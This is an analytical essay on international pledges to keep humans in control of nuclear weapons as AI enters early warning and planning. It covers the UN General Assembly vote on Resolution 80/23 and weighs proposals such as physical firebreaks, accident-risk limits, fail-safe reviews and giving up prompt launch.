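Without access to another country's command centres, a government has only that country's word that people there still exercise judgement. Jake Sullivan, President Biden's national security adviser, conceded in November 2024, when explaining the sentence that Biden and Xi had just affirmed, that neither country had been about to hand control of its nuclear weapons to AI. He still considered the sentence important as a statement about AI and nuclear doctrine and as a foundation for further work on nuclear risk and AI safety.

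Sullivan's concession helps the critics, because a promise not to do something nobody intended looks empty. His defence of the sentence depends on effects that do not require inspections.

### Effects that need no inspectors

Other governments can cite a public commitment. The statements by Pakistan, India and Russia that the Arms Control Association quotes all came after Biden and Xi had affirmed theirs. In December 2025 the UN General Assembly took note of the Biden–Xi sentence and urged "other similar explicit declarations". This doesn't prove that the sentence caused the later pledges, but Israel and North Korea are now the only nuclear-armed states that haven't made one.

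A pledge can also guide a state's own planners and suppliers. Verification is mostly not a problem here, because a government can inspect itself. Lawfare's *Too Much Too Soon* reports that Kathleen Hicks, the deputy secretary of defense, publicly repeated the *2022 Nuclear Posture Review*'s promise in November 2023. The Trump administration repeated versions of it in 2025 and 2026, so American officials have worked under roughly the same pledge for four years, through a change of president.

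How much the pledge affects procurement is less clear. The Defense Innovation Unit broke no nuclear pledge when it asked companies for missile-defence software that could run without a human. But a supplier that builds a fully autonomous mode for one customer will have it ready for the next, and a pledge affects what suppliers build only if someone writes it into the contract.

Domestic law can supply some of the verification and enforcement that the pledge lacks. In the United States, members of Congress with security clearances can question officials about programmes that foreign inspectors will never see, and Congress can withhold money. The 2022 pledges came before both Section 1638 and the Senate committee's draft ban on AI decisions to launch, but this doesn't show that the pledges led to either. Congress has so far shown more interest in the launch decision than in the warning and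 planning that come before it.

Breaking a pledge damages a state's reputation only if others find out. If a government openly gave a machine authority to launch, other states would know at once and would lose trust in it. If its officers gradually stopped checking a program's ratings, probably nobody abroad would notice, and its reputation would not suffer. The pledge is therefore most useful against the aggressor that Schwartz and Horowitz describe, which automates its launch decision to frighten others and so needs them to know.

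Sullivan hoped the sentence would lead to talks. In September 2026 the two governments agreed to hold a dialogue on AI, but that was nearly two years later, under the next American administration. The sentence may have made the dialogue easier to arrange, or the presidents might have agreed to it anyway.

### Is the promise empty?

Critics say that the pledge required no concessions from the countries that made it. The United States first sought such a commitment from China before the presidents' meeting in November 2023 but did not get one. The two sides did not even set up formal talks on the subject, and Biden's aides said only that Sullivan would keep discussing it with Wang Yi, China's chief foreign affairs official. Lawfare points out that the United States had already made the commitment unilaterally, so it would have given up nothing in a joint statement.

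China withheld the promise for another year, which is odd if it had nothing to lose by making it. It also declined to sign the Seoul Blueprint, which 60 countries adopted, according to GZERO Media (2024). Other governments hesitated too. In 2023 Bonnie Jenkins, the State Department's under secretary for arms control, explained why her department had dropped the nuclear clause from its declaration on military AI. She said many governments welcomed it, but the link between AI and nuclear weapons needed much more discussion, and she did not want the clause to become a "stumbling block".

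These refusals show that some governments saw a drawback to making the promise, though not necessarily a military one. Lawfare suggests that China distrusted the United States and may have valued the proposal less because it came from an adversary, a bias psychologists call reactive devaluation. The critics seem right that the narrow pledge required no visible change to anyone's forces, but they are wrong to infer that governments will sign any pledge that requires no such change.

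The pledge can be useful even if nobody planned to do what it forbids, because rules are easiest to agree on before anyone wants to break them. The Outer Space Treaty of 1967 banned nuclear weapons in orbit when neither superpower saw much military use for them there, and it set up no inspections of satellites. When American officials said in 2024 that Russia was developing a nuclear weapon for use against satellites, other governments could invoke a ban that already existed. Russia denied planning to put such a weapon in orbit, but it vetoed a Security Council resolution reaffirming the ban.

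The comparison with the space treaty makes the human-control pledges look stronger than they are, because the treaty is binding and governments can agree far more easily on whether an object is in orbit than on whether an officer is in control. The comparison supports the narrow pledge against an autonomous launch better than it supports the broad pledge.

### How much reassurance a cheap promise justifies

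A more serious criticism is that pledges give false reassurance, and Bayes' theorem helps to show when this criticism is fair. Suppose a government is 80 per cent confident that its rival will keep humans in control. How much a pledge should change that confidence depends on how often a state that intends to break the pledge would make it anyway. The figures in the table are illustrative.

| Illustrative case | Sincere states that pledge | Insincere states that pledge | Confidence after a pledge | Confidence after a refusal |
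|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nearly everyone pledges | 99% | 90% | 81% | 29% |
| Many refuse for unrelated reasons | 70% | 60% | 82% | 75% |
| Insincere states find pledging costly | 99% | 30% | 93% | 5% |

In the first case, the pledge raises confidence by only one percentage point, so a government would be wrong to relax because of it. A refusal would be much more informative. The second case is probably closer to the real world, because states refuse for reasons unrelated to their plans for AI. In that case, neither a pledge nor a refusal reveals much. The promise itself provides substantial reassurance only in the third case, which a state can create by adding something that would be hard to fake, such as detailed published rules or a law with penalties.

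Nobody has shown that a pledge has made any government less vigilant. Military planners' job is to doubt their rivals, so they are unlikely to trust a pledge that imposes no checks. Legislators and the public may be easier to reassure, especially when press reports describe a promise about all the actions informing a decision as a promise about the decision alone.

The last complaint is that the pledges distract from the work that precedes the leader's decision. The P3's clause covers that work, but the better-known Biden–Xi sentence does not. A government asked about its warning software can truthfully answer that a human will always decide. The 2025 United Nations debate offers some evidence on whether this happens.

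### The precedent of no-first-use

Nuclear-armed states have made unverifiable promises about their own decisions before. One example is the no-first-use pledge, a promise not to use nuclear weapons unless an enemy uses them first. China made this pledge on the day of its first nuclear test in October 1964 and has repeated it since. India has a similar policy but allows nuclear retaliation for a major chemical or biological attack. The Soviet Union made the pledge in 1982, and Russia dropped it in 1993.

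Western governments put little trust in the Soviet pledge. East German military records that came to light after the Cold War seemed to justify their doubts, suggesting that Warsaw Pact forces had trained for early nuclear strikes. China's pledge has had more defenders. For decades China had a small force and kept most of its warheads apart from its missiles, which left it poorly placed to strike first. Doubters reply that the force is now much larger, and that it is unclear whether China would keep the pledge after a conventional attack on its nuclear missiles or in a war over Taiwan.

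India and Pakistan had a version of this argument over two days in autumn 2025 in the General Assembly's First Committee, where all members debate disarmament. The United Nations' *First Committee, 21st plenary meeting* (2025) records India citing its no-first-use policy. The United Nations' *First Committee, 22nd plenary meeting* (2025) records Pakistan's accusation the next day that the sponsor of a resolution on nuclear danger, evidently India, was enlarging its arsenal and raising its nuclear forces' readiness. Pakistan was judging India by its forces and ignoring its declared policy.

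India applied the same standard to others a few days later, when it told the committee that moratoriums on producing bomb material are "voluntary, reversible, and not verifiable", unlike a treaty (United Nations, *First Committee, 23rd plenary meeting*, 2025). All three descriptions also fit no-first-use and human-control pledges, including India's own.

Rivals tend to believe an unverified pledge more when the way a state's nuclear forces are set up would make it hard to break. Pledges to keep humans in control are harder to believe because they have no equivalent to storing warheads miles from their missiles. Staffing and training offer some evidence of human control, but it is much weaker.

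In another respect, the narrow human-control pledge is easier to believe than a no-first-use pledge. A state losing a conventional war might be strongly tempted to use nuclear weapons first, but few leaders would want to let a machine decide whether to use them. The broad pledge lacks this advantage, because software that saves minutes in a warning centre is always tempting.

The two kinds of promise also depend on each other. A state that launches on a false warning will have used nuclear weapons first, even if its promise not to was sincere. If China moves towards launching on warning, as American officials expect, its no-first-use pledge will be only as reliable as its sensors and the people who interpret them.

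### What the General Assembly asked for

Resolution 80/23, which the UN General Assembly adopted on 1 December 2025, tested whether nuclear-armed states would accept wording on human control that they had not written. Mexico had been consulting other governments on the draft since July, and assured them that the text would create no new body or process and would not affect the UN budget.

The Assembly's opening demand is for human control and oversight of whole nuclear command systems until the weapons are eliminated. This is broader than any state's pledge, and it has no qualifier like the P3's "critical".

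The Assembly then urged nuclear-weapon states that had not yet done so to publish policies "affirming and operationalizing" human control. Operationalising a principle means turning it into procedures, so a state that complied would have to say more than that humans remain in charge. The policies were also to establish that systems with AI would not "autonomously initiate decisions" on nuclear use. The Assembly asked states to tell relevant forums how they were putting the policies into practice, but only voluntarily and "without prejudice to national security", so a government could withhold anything it considered secret.

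The Assembly's call to publish is addressed only to "nuclear-weapon states", a term that usually leaves out India, Israel, North Korea and Pakistan. The opening demand has no such limit.

The Assembly adopted the resolution by 118 votes to 9, with 44 abstentions. Six of the opponents were nuclear-armed: Britain, France, Israel, North Korea, Russia and the United States. The United Nations lists the other three as Argentina, Burundi and the Central African Republic. The remaining nuclear-armed states, China, India and Pakistan, abstained, so none of the nine voted in favour. Most of the available explanations come from the First Committee, which approved the draft on 31 October by 115 votes to 8, with 44 abstentions.

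| State | Vote in the Assembly | Reasons given |
|---|---|---|
| France, United Kingdom, United States | Against | The text does not sufficiently reflect AI's potential benefits |
| Russia | Against | Premature; key terms undefined; the subject belongs in wider talks, mainly among states with nuclear weapons |
| Israel, North Korea | Against | No explanation listed |
| China | Abstained | Reportedly similar to those of the other nuclear-weapon states |
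| India | Abstained | Concepts lack a common interpretation; AI could improve NC3; a technology should not be stigmatised |
| Pakistan | Abstained | Some risks left out; states differ in what they disclose about NC3 |

France, the United Kingdom and the United States gave their reason in a single sentence of their *Explanation of vote* (2025). In the next sentence they repeated their pledge to maintain human control and involvement, so they were objecting to this text while insisting that they accepted the principle.

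Russia's objection was more fundamental and extended its 2024 complaint about undefined terms. Its delegate told the committee that states have no shared understanding of "human control" or even of "artificial intelligence", and that any commitment made without one would be speculative and open to many interpretations. Critics make a similar case against all the existing pledges.

China's reasons are the hardest to establish. RSIS, a school of international studies in Singapore, reports only that they resembled those of the other nuclear-weapon states, but Russia's reasons differed from the P3's. In a statement on another resolution that week, China told the committee that countries should decide on nuclear transparency measures voluntarily and according to their own conditions, and it opposed turning such measures into uniform standards. China may have seen the call to publish policies as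 a step toward such standards, although the Assembly made the reporting voluntary.

Some of the resolution's supporters were also dissatisfied. Switzerland voted for it but, according to the United Nations transcript, told the committee that the resolution did not deal with the specific problems of ensuring human control over nuclear weapons and was too vague about next steps. Switzerland thought the resolution could have included more on how AI might help reduce the risk of nuclear war. It also abstained on a paragraph about AI's technical limitations, which it thought confused the weaknesses of AI with those of digital systems in general and might overstate the chance that an AI error would directly cause a nuclear incident.

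Egypt made the opposite complaint, regretting that Mexico had given up much of the draft's original ambition in search of agreement and that the nuclear-weapon states had still refused to support it. The concessions may have won over other governments, as Switzerland suggested, but no nuclear-armed state voted for the draft.

### Why no nuclear-armed state voted in favour

States did disagree about AI's benefits. The only opportunities the Assembly mentioned concerned disarmament, such as better verification, though it also expressed a general wish that AI should reduce risk. It did not mention that AI might filter out false alarms. Australia and Switzerland wanted more on the benefits, and Japan said it abstained because of the balance between risks and opportunities.

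But Australia and Switzerland voted in favour despite this complaint, and Japan and India only abstained. The complaint is a weak explanation for why the P3 voted against a principle they say they already follow. It is probably sincere, but something else must have led them to vote no rather than abstain.

Secrecy is a plausible motive for all nine states. Pakistan came closest to saying so when it objected that the text overlooked differences in what states disclose about their NC3, and Russia called the subject extremely sensitive. But the text met much of this concern by making the reports voluntary and exempting national security, so a state worried only about secrets could have voted yes and reported nothing.

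Dislike of the forum explains Russia's vote better than that of the United States. Russia wanted the discussion to take place mainly among states with nuclear weapons. The United States had broader objections, which it stated when it opposed a separate resolution on military AI in the same session. *U.S., Russia Oppose UN Resolutions on Military Use of AI* (Klare, 2025) quotes the US warning against a "global governance regime" that would centralise control over a critical technology. The United States had voted for a similar resolution in 2024, before President Trump returned to office.

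France and Britain, however, were not among the five states that opposed the wider resolution, so they had no general objection to discussing military AI at the United Nations. The UN was not the only obstacle for the United States and China, which both declined to join a declaration at the next summit in the Seoul series, held in Spain, according to Geopolitechs' *U.S. and China Decline to Join Military AI Responsibility Declaration*.

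A wish to keep their options open seems the best explanation for the British and French votes, and part of the explanation for the others. The P3 decide which actions are "critical" and what counts as "involvement" under their own pledge, whereas the resolution could lead other governments to ask how a particular warning program remains under human control and why no policy on it has been published. RSIS similarly infers from the opposition of four of the five recognised nuclear-weapon states that even a non-binding text can create expectations, and that these states wanted to guard against them.

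If that is right, the votes are evidence that declarations have some value, since states would have little reason to resist words that could never affect them. This evidence is limited, because voting no carried little risk and no government has admitted to this motive. The P3 may instead dislike texts that tie every demand to the elimination of nuclear weapons, as this one does, although they did not give that as a reason.

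The debate also gives some support to the critics' point about attention, because some governments focused on the leader's decision even though the resolution also covered the systems that inform it. The Assembly demanded human control of whole command systems, and the resolution's preamble warned of distorted information and shortened response times. Yet when Australia explained its support, it described the text as a signal about human control of "the decision to use nuclear weapons". India and Pakistan, explaining their abstentions, each affirmed that humans would or should take such decisions but made no comparable promise about warning or planning.

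Reaching Critical Will's *Draft Resolutions, Voting Results, and Explanations of Vote from First Committee 2025* lists separate votes on only two paragraphs of the resolution, the one about AI's technical limitations and the one that kept the subject on the agenda. Pakistan voted for both in committee but abstained on the resolution as a whole, so at least one nuclear-armed state was willing to go on discussing the problem at the United Nations. The demand for human control was not voted on separately, so the record doesn't show whether the P3, or any other state, would have accepted it on its own.

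The Assembly placed the subject on the provisional agenda of its next session, which opened in September 2026. It is unclear whether Mexico or another government then proposed a successor text and, if so, how the nuclear-armed states voted. The Observer Research Foundation's *The UNGA Blueprint on AI in NC3* (2026) describes rivalry and uneven commitments as limits on the first resolution. Another vote on a similar package would probably produce a similar result. A separate vote on the opening demand would be more informative, because a state that opposed it could not blame its vote on the rest of the text.

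## Proposals to make the pledges specific

Even if a government accepts the principle of human control, its officers still need to know what to do when an assessment comes from AI. The Arms Control Association's *AI and Nuclear Command* (2026) argues that cooperative security agreements should turn the principle into "operational safeguards". Specialists disagree about which safeguards would work. Some would ban particular connections or uses of AI, and others would cap the risk of an accident, have a state's own experts look for weak points, or give leaders more time.

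In a Washington speech on 11 September, *Mitigating the Risks of AI Integration into Nuclear Weapons Operations*, Shanahan (2026) said the gravest risks might come from AI that changes what commanders believe, speeds up their decisions and increasingly acts for them, rather than from giving AI authority over nuclear weapons. He also warned of "epistemic capture", which he considers more insidious than automation bias. The term suggests that commanders get their whole picture of a crisis from a machine and so have no independent reason to doubt it. A remedy that only kept AI away from the launch order would not address most of his concerns.

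### Firebreaks and a ban on AI targeting

In July 2026 Kimball proposed that nuclear-armed states build automated "firebreaks" into their command systems to block any step towards nuclear use until a human approves it. For example, algorithms that assist early warning would stay physically disconnected from launch authority. To do this, a state would have to find every data link between a warning program and the equipment that sends launch orders, and replace each one with a person who reads the assessment and passes it on.

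In the United States, this might change little at the top, where officers already brief the president by voice. It would require bigger changes lower down, because the Pentagon plans to integrate its nuclear and conventional networks, and each shared network is another possible path to the launch equipment. The gap would also protect against another danger Kimball fears, that badly configured conventional software could trigger nuclear use by accident.

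A physical gap is stronger than a software tripwire, which a faulty update or an intruder could disable. But a treaty would need more exact wording. Launch authority belongs to the president, and a warning system disconnected from the president would be useless, so Kimball presumably means the equipment that transmits the order. He also applies the rule to algorithms that assist "launch systems", which could hardly work if they were cut off from that equipment. Negotiators would have to decide which launch-related tasks, if any, AI could do.

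In a Stockholm International Peace Research Institute (SIPRI) report, *Pragmatic Approaches to Governance at the Artificial Intelligence–Nuclear Nexus*, Su, Wan and colleagues (2025) suggest a shutdown mechanism as another fail-safe. The idea comes from a promise major technology companies made at a civilian AI summit in Seoul in 2024. Switching off a warning program during an alarm would be safe only if officers could still work without it. *Artificial Intelligence in Nuclear Operations* (2023), a study by the American research organisation CNA, lists the loss of human skills among the risks of AI, so officers would have to keep practising the older procedure.

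Even with a physical gap and an off switch, a president could believe a false assessment or choose from a bad list of options. Kimball's other firebreak addresses the list. He would bar AI-assisted software from selecting targets for nuclear war plans and from "adaptive nuclear targeting", which means revising the targets during a nuclear war. Without AI, planners would work more slowly, and they would presumably lose the software that Pranay Vaddi wants to show a president which targets other weapons have already destroyed.

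Robert Peters of the Heritage Foundation, a conservative think tank, wants nearly the opposite. Peters (2026), in *AI Can Play a Limited but Crucial Role With Nuclear Weapons*, agrees that humans must decide, but he would have commanders ask a model which nuclear strike would be most likely to end a war and which would be most likely to provoke an all-out response. He imagines a model that predicts how China would react if the United States destroyed a naval base on Hainan island with conventional weapons:

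| China's imagined response | Predicted chance |
|---|---|
| Large conventional attacks on American bases in Guam and Japan | 68% |
| Nothing | 20% |
| Nuclear strike on the American base in Guam | 10% |
| Nuclear strike on Hawaii | 2% |

Commanders would treat this as one input among several. Peters argues that if models can predict such reactions better than humans, it would be irresponsible not to use them, but nobody can check whether they do. If the model had given Guam a 3 per cent chance instead of 10, no record of similar crises would show which figure was better, yet a president might order the attack at one figure and not at the other. The case for banning such software from wartime briefings therefore seems stronger than the case for using it.

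The case for banning AI models from all planning is weaker. In peacetime, human planners could choose the targets and then ask a model for enemy reactions they had overlooked, without letting it rank the options or give percentages. Kimball's wording might already permit this, since the model would not select anything.

Foreign inspectors could look for a cable between two systems, but they would have little chance of catching a planner who used a forbidden program, because the planner's work would look the same from outside with or without it.

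AI agents, which carry out tasks with little supervision, create another problem for any list of forbidden actions. In a summary on the Center for a New American Security website (CNAS 2026), Shanahan warns that giving such an agent a goal will be far easier than writing a full specification. A physical gap is less affected by this problem because its designers do not have to foresee what an agent might try.

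### A limit on the risk of accidents

Saltini and Pan (2024), in *Beyond Human-in-the-Loop*, think that requiring a human in the loop is the wrong kind of rule, and they draw their alternative from civil nuclear power. American regulators once prescribed safety features for reactors without calculating how likely each accident was. A 1975 study began to calculate these probabilities, and the Nuclear Regulatory Commission did much more of this after the 1979 accident at Three Mile Island.

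The commission also began to set required results and let operators choose how to achieve them. It gives the example of a skydiver, whose parachute must open above 5,000 feet, whether by a ripcord or an automatic device. In 1986 it set a benchmark that a reactor should have a large release of radioactive material less than once in a million years of operation.

Saltini and Pan propose a general goal for nuclear command, that AI should not increase the risk of nuclear use, and a measurable limit, such as a chance of accidental launch below 1 in 10 million a year. If each of the nine nuclear-armed states only just met that limit, the combined chance would be about 1 in 1.1 million a year.

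A state would estimate its own risk with an event tree, a diagram that starts with a fault and branches at each safeguard that might stop it. Saltini and Pan give the example of an AI program that invents data about a threat. Other systems may correct the data, or officers may check them against the source. If both safeguards fail, somebody drafts a strike recommendation based on the false data. Multiplying the chances of failure along a branch gives the risk from that fault, and adding the risks from all the faults gives the total.

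The figures below are invented. They assume one false attack report a year and add a last safeguard, the leader.

| Illustrative case | Other systems miss the error | Officers miss it | Leader launches | Accidental launch, per year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Officers and leader have independent information | 1 in 100 | 1 in 100 | 1 in 1,000 | 1 in 10 million |
| Officers see only the fused display | 1 in 100 | 1 in 10 | 1 in 1,000 | 1 in 1 million |
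| Leader also relies on that display | 1 in 100 | 1 in 10 | 1 in 10 | 1 in 10,000 |

The risk varies a thousandfold across the cases, even though all of them have a human in the loop. This supports Saltini and Pan's main claim that pledges of human control offer "little more than an illusion of safety" unless each state can keep the risk below a limit. Their method also covers the upstream steps that the narrow pledges leave out, because a launch that a president orders on false data counts as an accident.

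Measuring the risk is much harder. Historians know of no accidental nuclear launch in the eight decades since 1945. If the annual risk was constant, that record shows with 95 per cent confidence only that it was below about 3.7 per cent. Confirming a limit of 1 in 10 million a year in the same way would take about 30 million years without an accidental launch.

Testing the safeguards one by one is more practical, but only for some of them. A military would need about 300 exercises in which officers caught every false report to show, with the same confidence, that they miss fewer than 1 in 100. To show that a leader launches in fewer than 1 in 1,000 cases, it would need about 3,000 exercises, more than any president will take part in. People who know they are in an exercise may also be more sceptical than they would be in a war.

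Saltini and Pan concede that the method is weak on human and organisational failures, and they would keep several layers of safeguards, as reactor regulators do. The comparison with reactors is also weak because an enemy can study a warning system and create the conditions in which it fails. The frequency of false reports can therefore change after engineers have measured it.

The general goal looks easier to test than the number, because it needs only a comparison. Trials of crews with and without the new software would show which crews accepted fewer false alarms and missed fewer attacks, though they would not reveal the yearly risk of accidental war.

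Outsiders could check the limit only by examining the event tree, which would show them how to deceive the system. Otherwise they would have to trust the state's figure. Saltini and Pan accept that states may find the risk impossible to quantify with confidence, or unacceptable even at the lowest level they can achieve. They still think trying is worthwhile, because it would show how little a promise of human control guarantees. That is a good reason for a state to estimate the risk privately, but publishing the estimate could do harm, because a single precise-looking number might reassure people more than the tests behind it justify.

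### Reviews by a state's own experts

The Nuclear Threat Initiative wants every nuclear-armed state to carry out fail-safe reviews that take AI into account. A fail-safe review is a periodic, independent examination of how an accident, a mistake or an unauthorised person could lead to nuclear use. Earlier reviewers could assume that systems behaved largely as designed, that testers could validate them and that human judgement was central, but the Initiative warns that these assumptions may no longer hold.

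Finding qualified reviewers would be difficult. The Nuclear Threat Initiative says that people who build the most advanced models generally do not understand nuclear operations, and that many nuclear operators and policymakers do not understand advanced AI. A government would have to put both kinds of expert on one team and give them access to some of its most secret systems.

Reviewers would also need access to the conventional command and surveillance systems that worry Shanahan. Inspecting software alone would not be enough. Perry World House's *Emerging Technology Pathways to Risk Reduction and the Global Nuclear Landscape* (2026) argues that AI's military consequences depend more on organisations than on any one model's capabilities. Reviewers could take the briefing from a recent exercise and trace each statement in it back to a sensor, a person or a program. Any statement they could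 not trace would show where AI had entered unnoticed.

Su and colleagues want any future review like the one the United States carried out in 2022 to cover technical failures of AI and threats to information security. They say states that already cooperate could develop a common method for assessing these risks, and compare this with past cooperation on permissive action links, coded locks that prevent anyone without the code from arming a nuclear weapon. The Federation of American Scientists' *Develop a Risk Assessment Framework for AI Integration* proposes such a method for American nuclear command, control and communications (NC3). A standard method would make it harder for each office to understate the risks of its own software.

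Reviews can examine every problem that arises before a leader decides, including warnings that merge data from several sources, biased lists of options and lost decision time, but they can't fix these problems by themselves. The armed forces control what reviewers can see, and a government can ignore the reviewers' findings. Foreign governments would learn little beyond the fact that a review took place and perhaps who led it. They would still benefit if the review worked, because keeping a false alarm from reaching a Russian or American president makes both countries safer.

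### Definitions, reports and rules of conduct

Governments define NC3 differently. Su and colleagues report that in China the term refers mainly to software and applications for technical command systems, which is much narrower than the American definition. China and the United States could therefore both promise human control of NC3 but mean different systems. The SIPRI researchers also say that states disagree about how human control should apply to nuclear systems, citing a paper that three of them published in March 2025.

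They recommend examining nuclear command function by function. States would name the AI features they find destabilising, ask how each might cause problems in a particular function, and discuss how to reduce the risk. Some published doctrine provides a starting point. Russia's doctrine of November 2024 refers to receiving data on missile launches and to judging whether a conventional attack poses a critical threat. India has published its command structure, in which only a political council can authorise nuclear use and an executive council informs that council's decisions. Each government could state what a person does at each of these steps and what evidence that person sees.

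Negotiators could borrow language from the debate on autonomous weapons. According to a 2024 United Nations report on that debate, which Su and colleagues summarise, operators need enough information about a system and its setting, the ability to exercise judgement and change the objective, and a way to interrupt or deactivate the system. In early warning, this could mean that an officer must see the separate sensor reports and be able to withhold the program's assessment from the next level of command. Such a definition would settle several of the cases that the P3's clause leaves unclear.

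Agreeing on definitions would leave governments less free to reinterpret their pledges, which is probably why they have not done it. Some non-nuclear states have a different objection. According to Su and colleagues, their officials said in private meetings that a principle of human control might legitimise human decisions to use nuclear weapons. SIPRI gives this objection as the reason the nuclear clause was dropped from the American declaration of 2023.

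**Reporting.** Kimball proposes that nuclear-armed states report regularly to a standing group of governmental experts on the AI tools in their command systems and the safeguards they have adopted. The group would also discuss further limits. Resolution 80/23 asked only for voluntary reports, but in his September article Kimball wrote that military officials "should be required to report regularly" and called for independent audits. He did not specify who would conduct the audits or what the auditors could see, and those details would determine whether an audit was more useful than a report.

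Even unaudited reports could be useful if the group kept asking the same questions. If a state reported in 2027 that two officers reviewed each alert, and in 2029 that only one did, the experts could ask why the number had changed, even though they could not tell whether either report was true. Reports would therefore be most useful against gradual automation, in which no single step looks like a violation.

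Su and colleagues also suggest rules for how armed forces use AI, modelled on two agreements between the United States and the Soviet Union, the 1972 agreement on incidents at sea and the 1989 agreement on dangerous military activities. Similar rules could cover the use of AI to track another country's missile submarines. SIPRI mentions an Australian, British and American test of algorithms that process sonar data to find Chinese submarines. Limits on such tracking would ease the fear of losing a retaliatory force, which can leave a leader less time to decide whether to launch.

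States can observe some of this conduct, such as a drone closely following a submarine, but they cannot observe recordings being analyzed on land. They can also see attacks. Su and colleagues report that AI-guided Ukrainian drones damaged Russian early-warning radar sites, warning aircraft and strategic bombers in 2024 and 2025. A rule against striking warning sites would protect the evidence a leader needs in a crisis, but a country fighting an invasion would be reluctant to spare any radar or bomber that the invader could use against it.

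### Giving up prompt launch

Kimball also wants nuclear-armed states to move away from plans for prompt retaliation and to agree that the sole purpose of nuclear weapons is to deter nuclear attack. Only the change to retaliation plans would give a leader more time to decide, because a state with a sole-purpose policy could still launch within minutes of a nuclear warning. But a sole-purpose policy would rule out nuclear use in response to a conventional attack or a cyberattack, so a program that exaggerated such an attack would be less likely to start a nuclear war.

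If a state gave up launch under attack, its leader would wait until weapons had exploded before retaliating. A false alarm would become obvious within about half an hour, when nothing arrived. As long as the leader kept to the policy, the state would not launch on a false alarm whatever the software did, even if the fused display was wrong, the officer confirmed it out of habit and the leader believed it.

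A state that gave up launching under attack would have to rely on weapons, communications and leaders that could survive a first strike. The United States would have to accept that it might lose its silo-based missiles. Chambers and colleagues would keep the option of launching under attack because it makes a disarming strike riskier for the enemy. That argument is weaker for a country whose submarines are safe, but better submarine tracking could strengthen it. Su and colleagues warn that a state may move towards launch on warning if AI threatens its retaliatory force, and find that states seem to be holding to such postures more firmly than before. A change of posture would therefore last longer if rules of conduct also protected submarines.

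Outsiders could watch a state dismantle its silos, or send inspectors to confirm that it had taken the warheads off its missiles, but they could not confirm that it had deleted the option of prompt launch from its war plans. If the missiles stayed ready, a president could go back to that option in a crisis.

### The proposals compared

| Proposal | What it requires | Upstream problem it addresses | Main cost | Could outsiders check it? |
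|---|---|---|---|---|
| Physical gap between warning software and launch equipment | Removing data links | None directly; it prevents a machine launch | Less integrated networks | Partly, at declared sites |
| Ban on AI in nuclear targeting | Planners who work without AI | Menus that AI has shaped | Slower planning, above all in war | Hardly at all |
| Limit on the risk of accidental launch | Event trees and repeated tests of software and crews | False warnings and deference to machines | Many exercises; false precision | Only by learning the system's weak points |
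| Fail-safe reviews | Independent experts with secret access | Potentially all of them | Scarce staff; unwelcome findings | Only that a review took place |
| Shared definitions | Agreement on each function | Vague terms such as "critical" | Less room to reinterpret a pledge | Not directly, but other checks become easier |
| Reports to an expert group | Regular answers, ideally with audits | Gradual automation | Some loss of secrecy | Consistency, but not accuracy without audits |
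| Rules of conduct | Limits on tracking submarines or attacking warning sites | Outside pressure on decision time | Lost military advantage | Often, when the conduct is visible |
| Giving up prompt launch | New plans and forces that can survive an attack | Short deadlines and false warnings | Silo missiles at risk | Dismantled silos, yes; war plans, no |

A government acting alone could most easily start with a fail-safe review and a physical gap, since both reduce its own risk of error even if its rivals do nothing. Giving up prompt launch would protect a leader's judgement more than any rule about software, but it would require the most from the armed forces. The targeting ban has the worst balance of benefits and drawbacks of the eight proposals, because a government would give up a possible military advantage and nobody could tell whether others had done the same.

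### Would detailed rules do harm?

Critics worry that detailed rules would block tools that make accidents less likely. Agahi (2026) notes in *Before the Warning Becomes a Crisis* that AI could improve how early-warning systems process, verify and present information. CNA lists four ways AI could reduce nuclear risk: making the weapons safer and more secure, helping the forces survive, giving leaders more time to decide, and supporting de-escalation. *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Weapons* names predictive maintenance as another possible use.

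This would be a strong objection to a total ban on AI in nuclear command, but the proposals above are narrower. Kimball's physical gap would still allow AI in the warning centre. Saltini and Pan favour a limit on risk because it does not single out any technology, so a tool that prevented more accidents than it caused would make the limit easier to meet. CNA also names five areas in which AI's effect on nuclear risk would depend on who used it, how and for what purpose, which supports rules for particular uses over a general ban.

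Rules may also go out of date, since a clause about today's language models might not fit whatever replaces them. Saltini and Pan would avoid this by specifying the required result rather than the technology, while Perry World House relies on armed forces adopting AI slowly. Both approaches suit the warning network better than the president's staff, who could start using a new commercial model within a day.

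Detailed rules could also reveal weaknesses. An event tree shows an enemy which safeguard fails most often, and a report on review procedures may show how long officers take to complete a review. Fail-safe reviews avoid this problem by keeping their findings secret. States that report to an expert group could publish their methods and withhold the results. But leaving out everything that could help an attacker may make a report too general to reassure anyone.

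Dodge and Hochberg (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence Arms Control Would be a Disastrous Mistake*, oppose AI arms control in general. They argue that China would cheat while American law held the United States to its promises, and that past treaties limited what the United States could learn about the weapons they covered, so a country that cheated ended up knowing more. Their argument counts heavily against the targeting ban, which a rival could gain an advantage by breaking in secret.

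The argument is much weaker against the other proposals. A limit on accident risk would require a state to study its systems more closely, and a fail-safe review needs no treaty. Dodge and Hochberg think the best counter to a sophisticated AI is a better one. A better model may help against an enemy's AI, but if the United States connected it to the launch equipment, it could mistake a cloud for a missile and cause an accident whether or not China had cheated.
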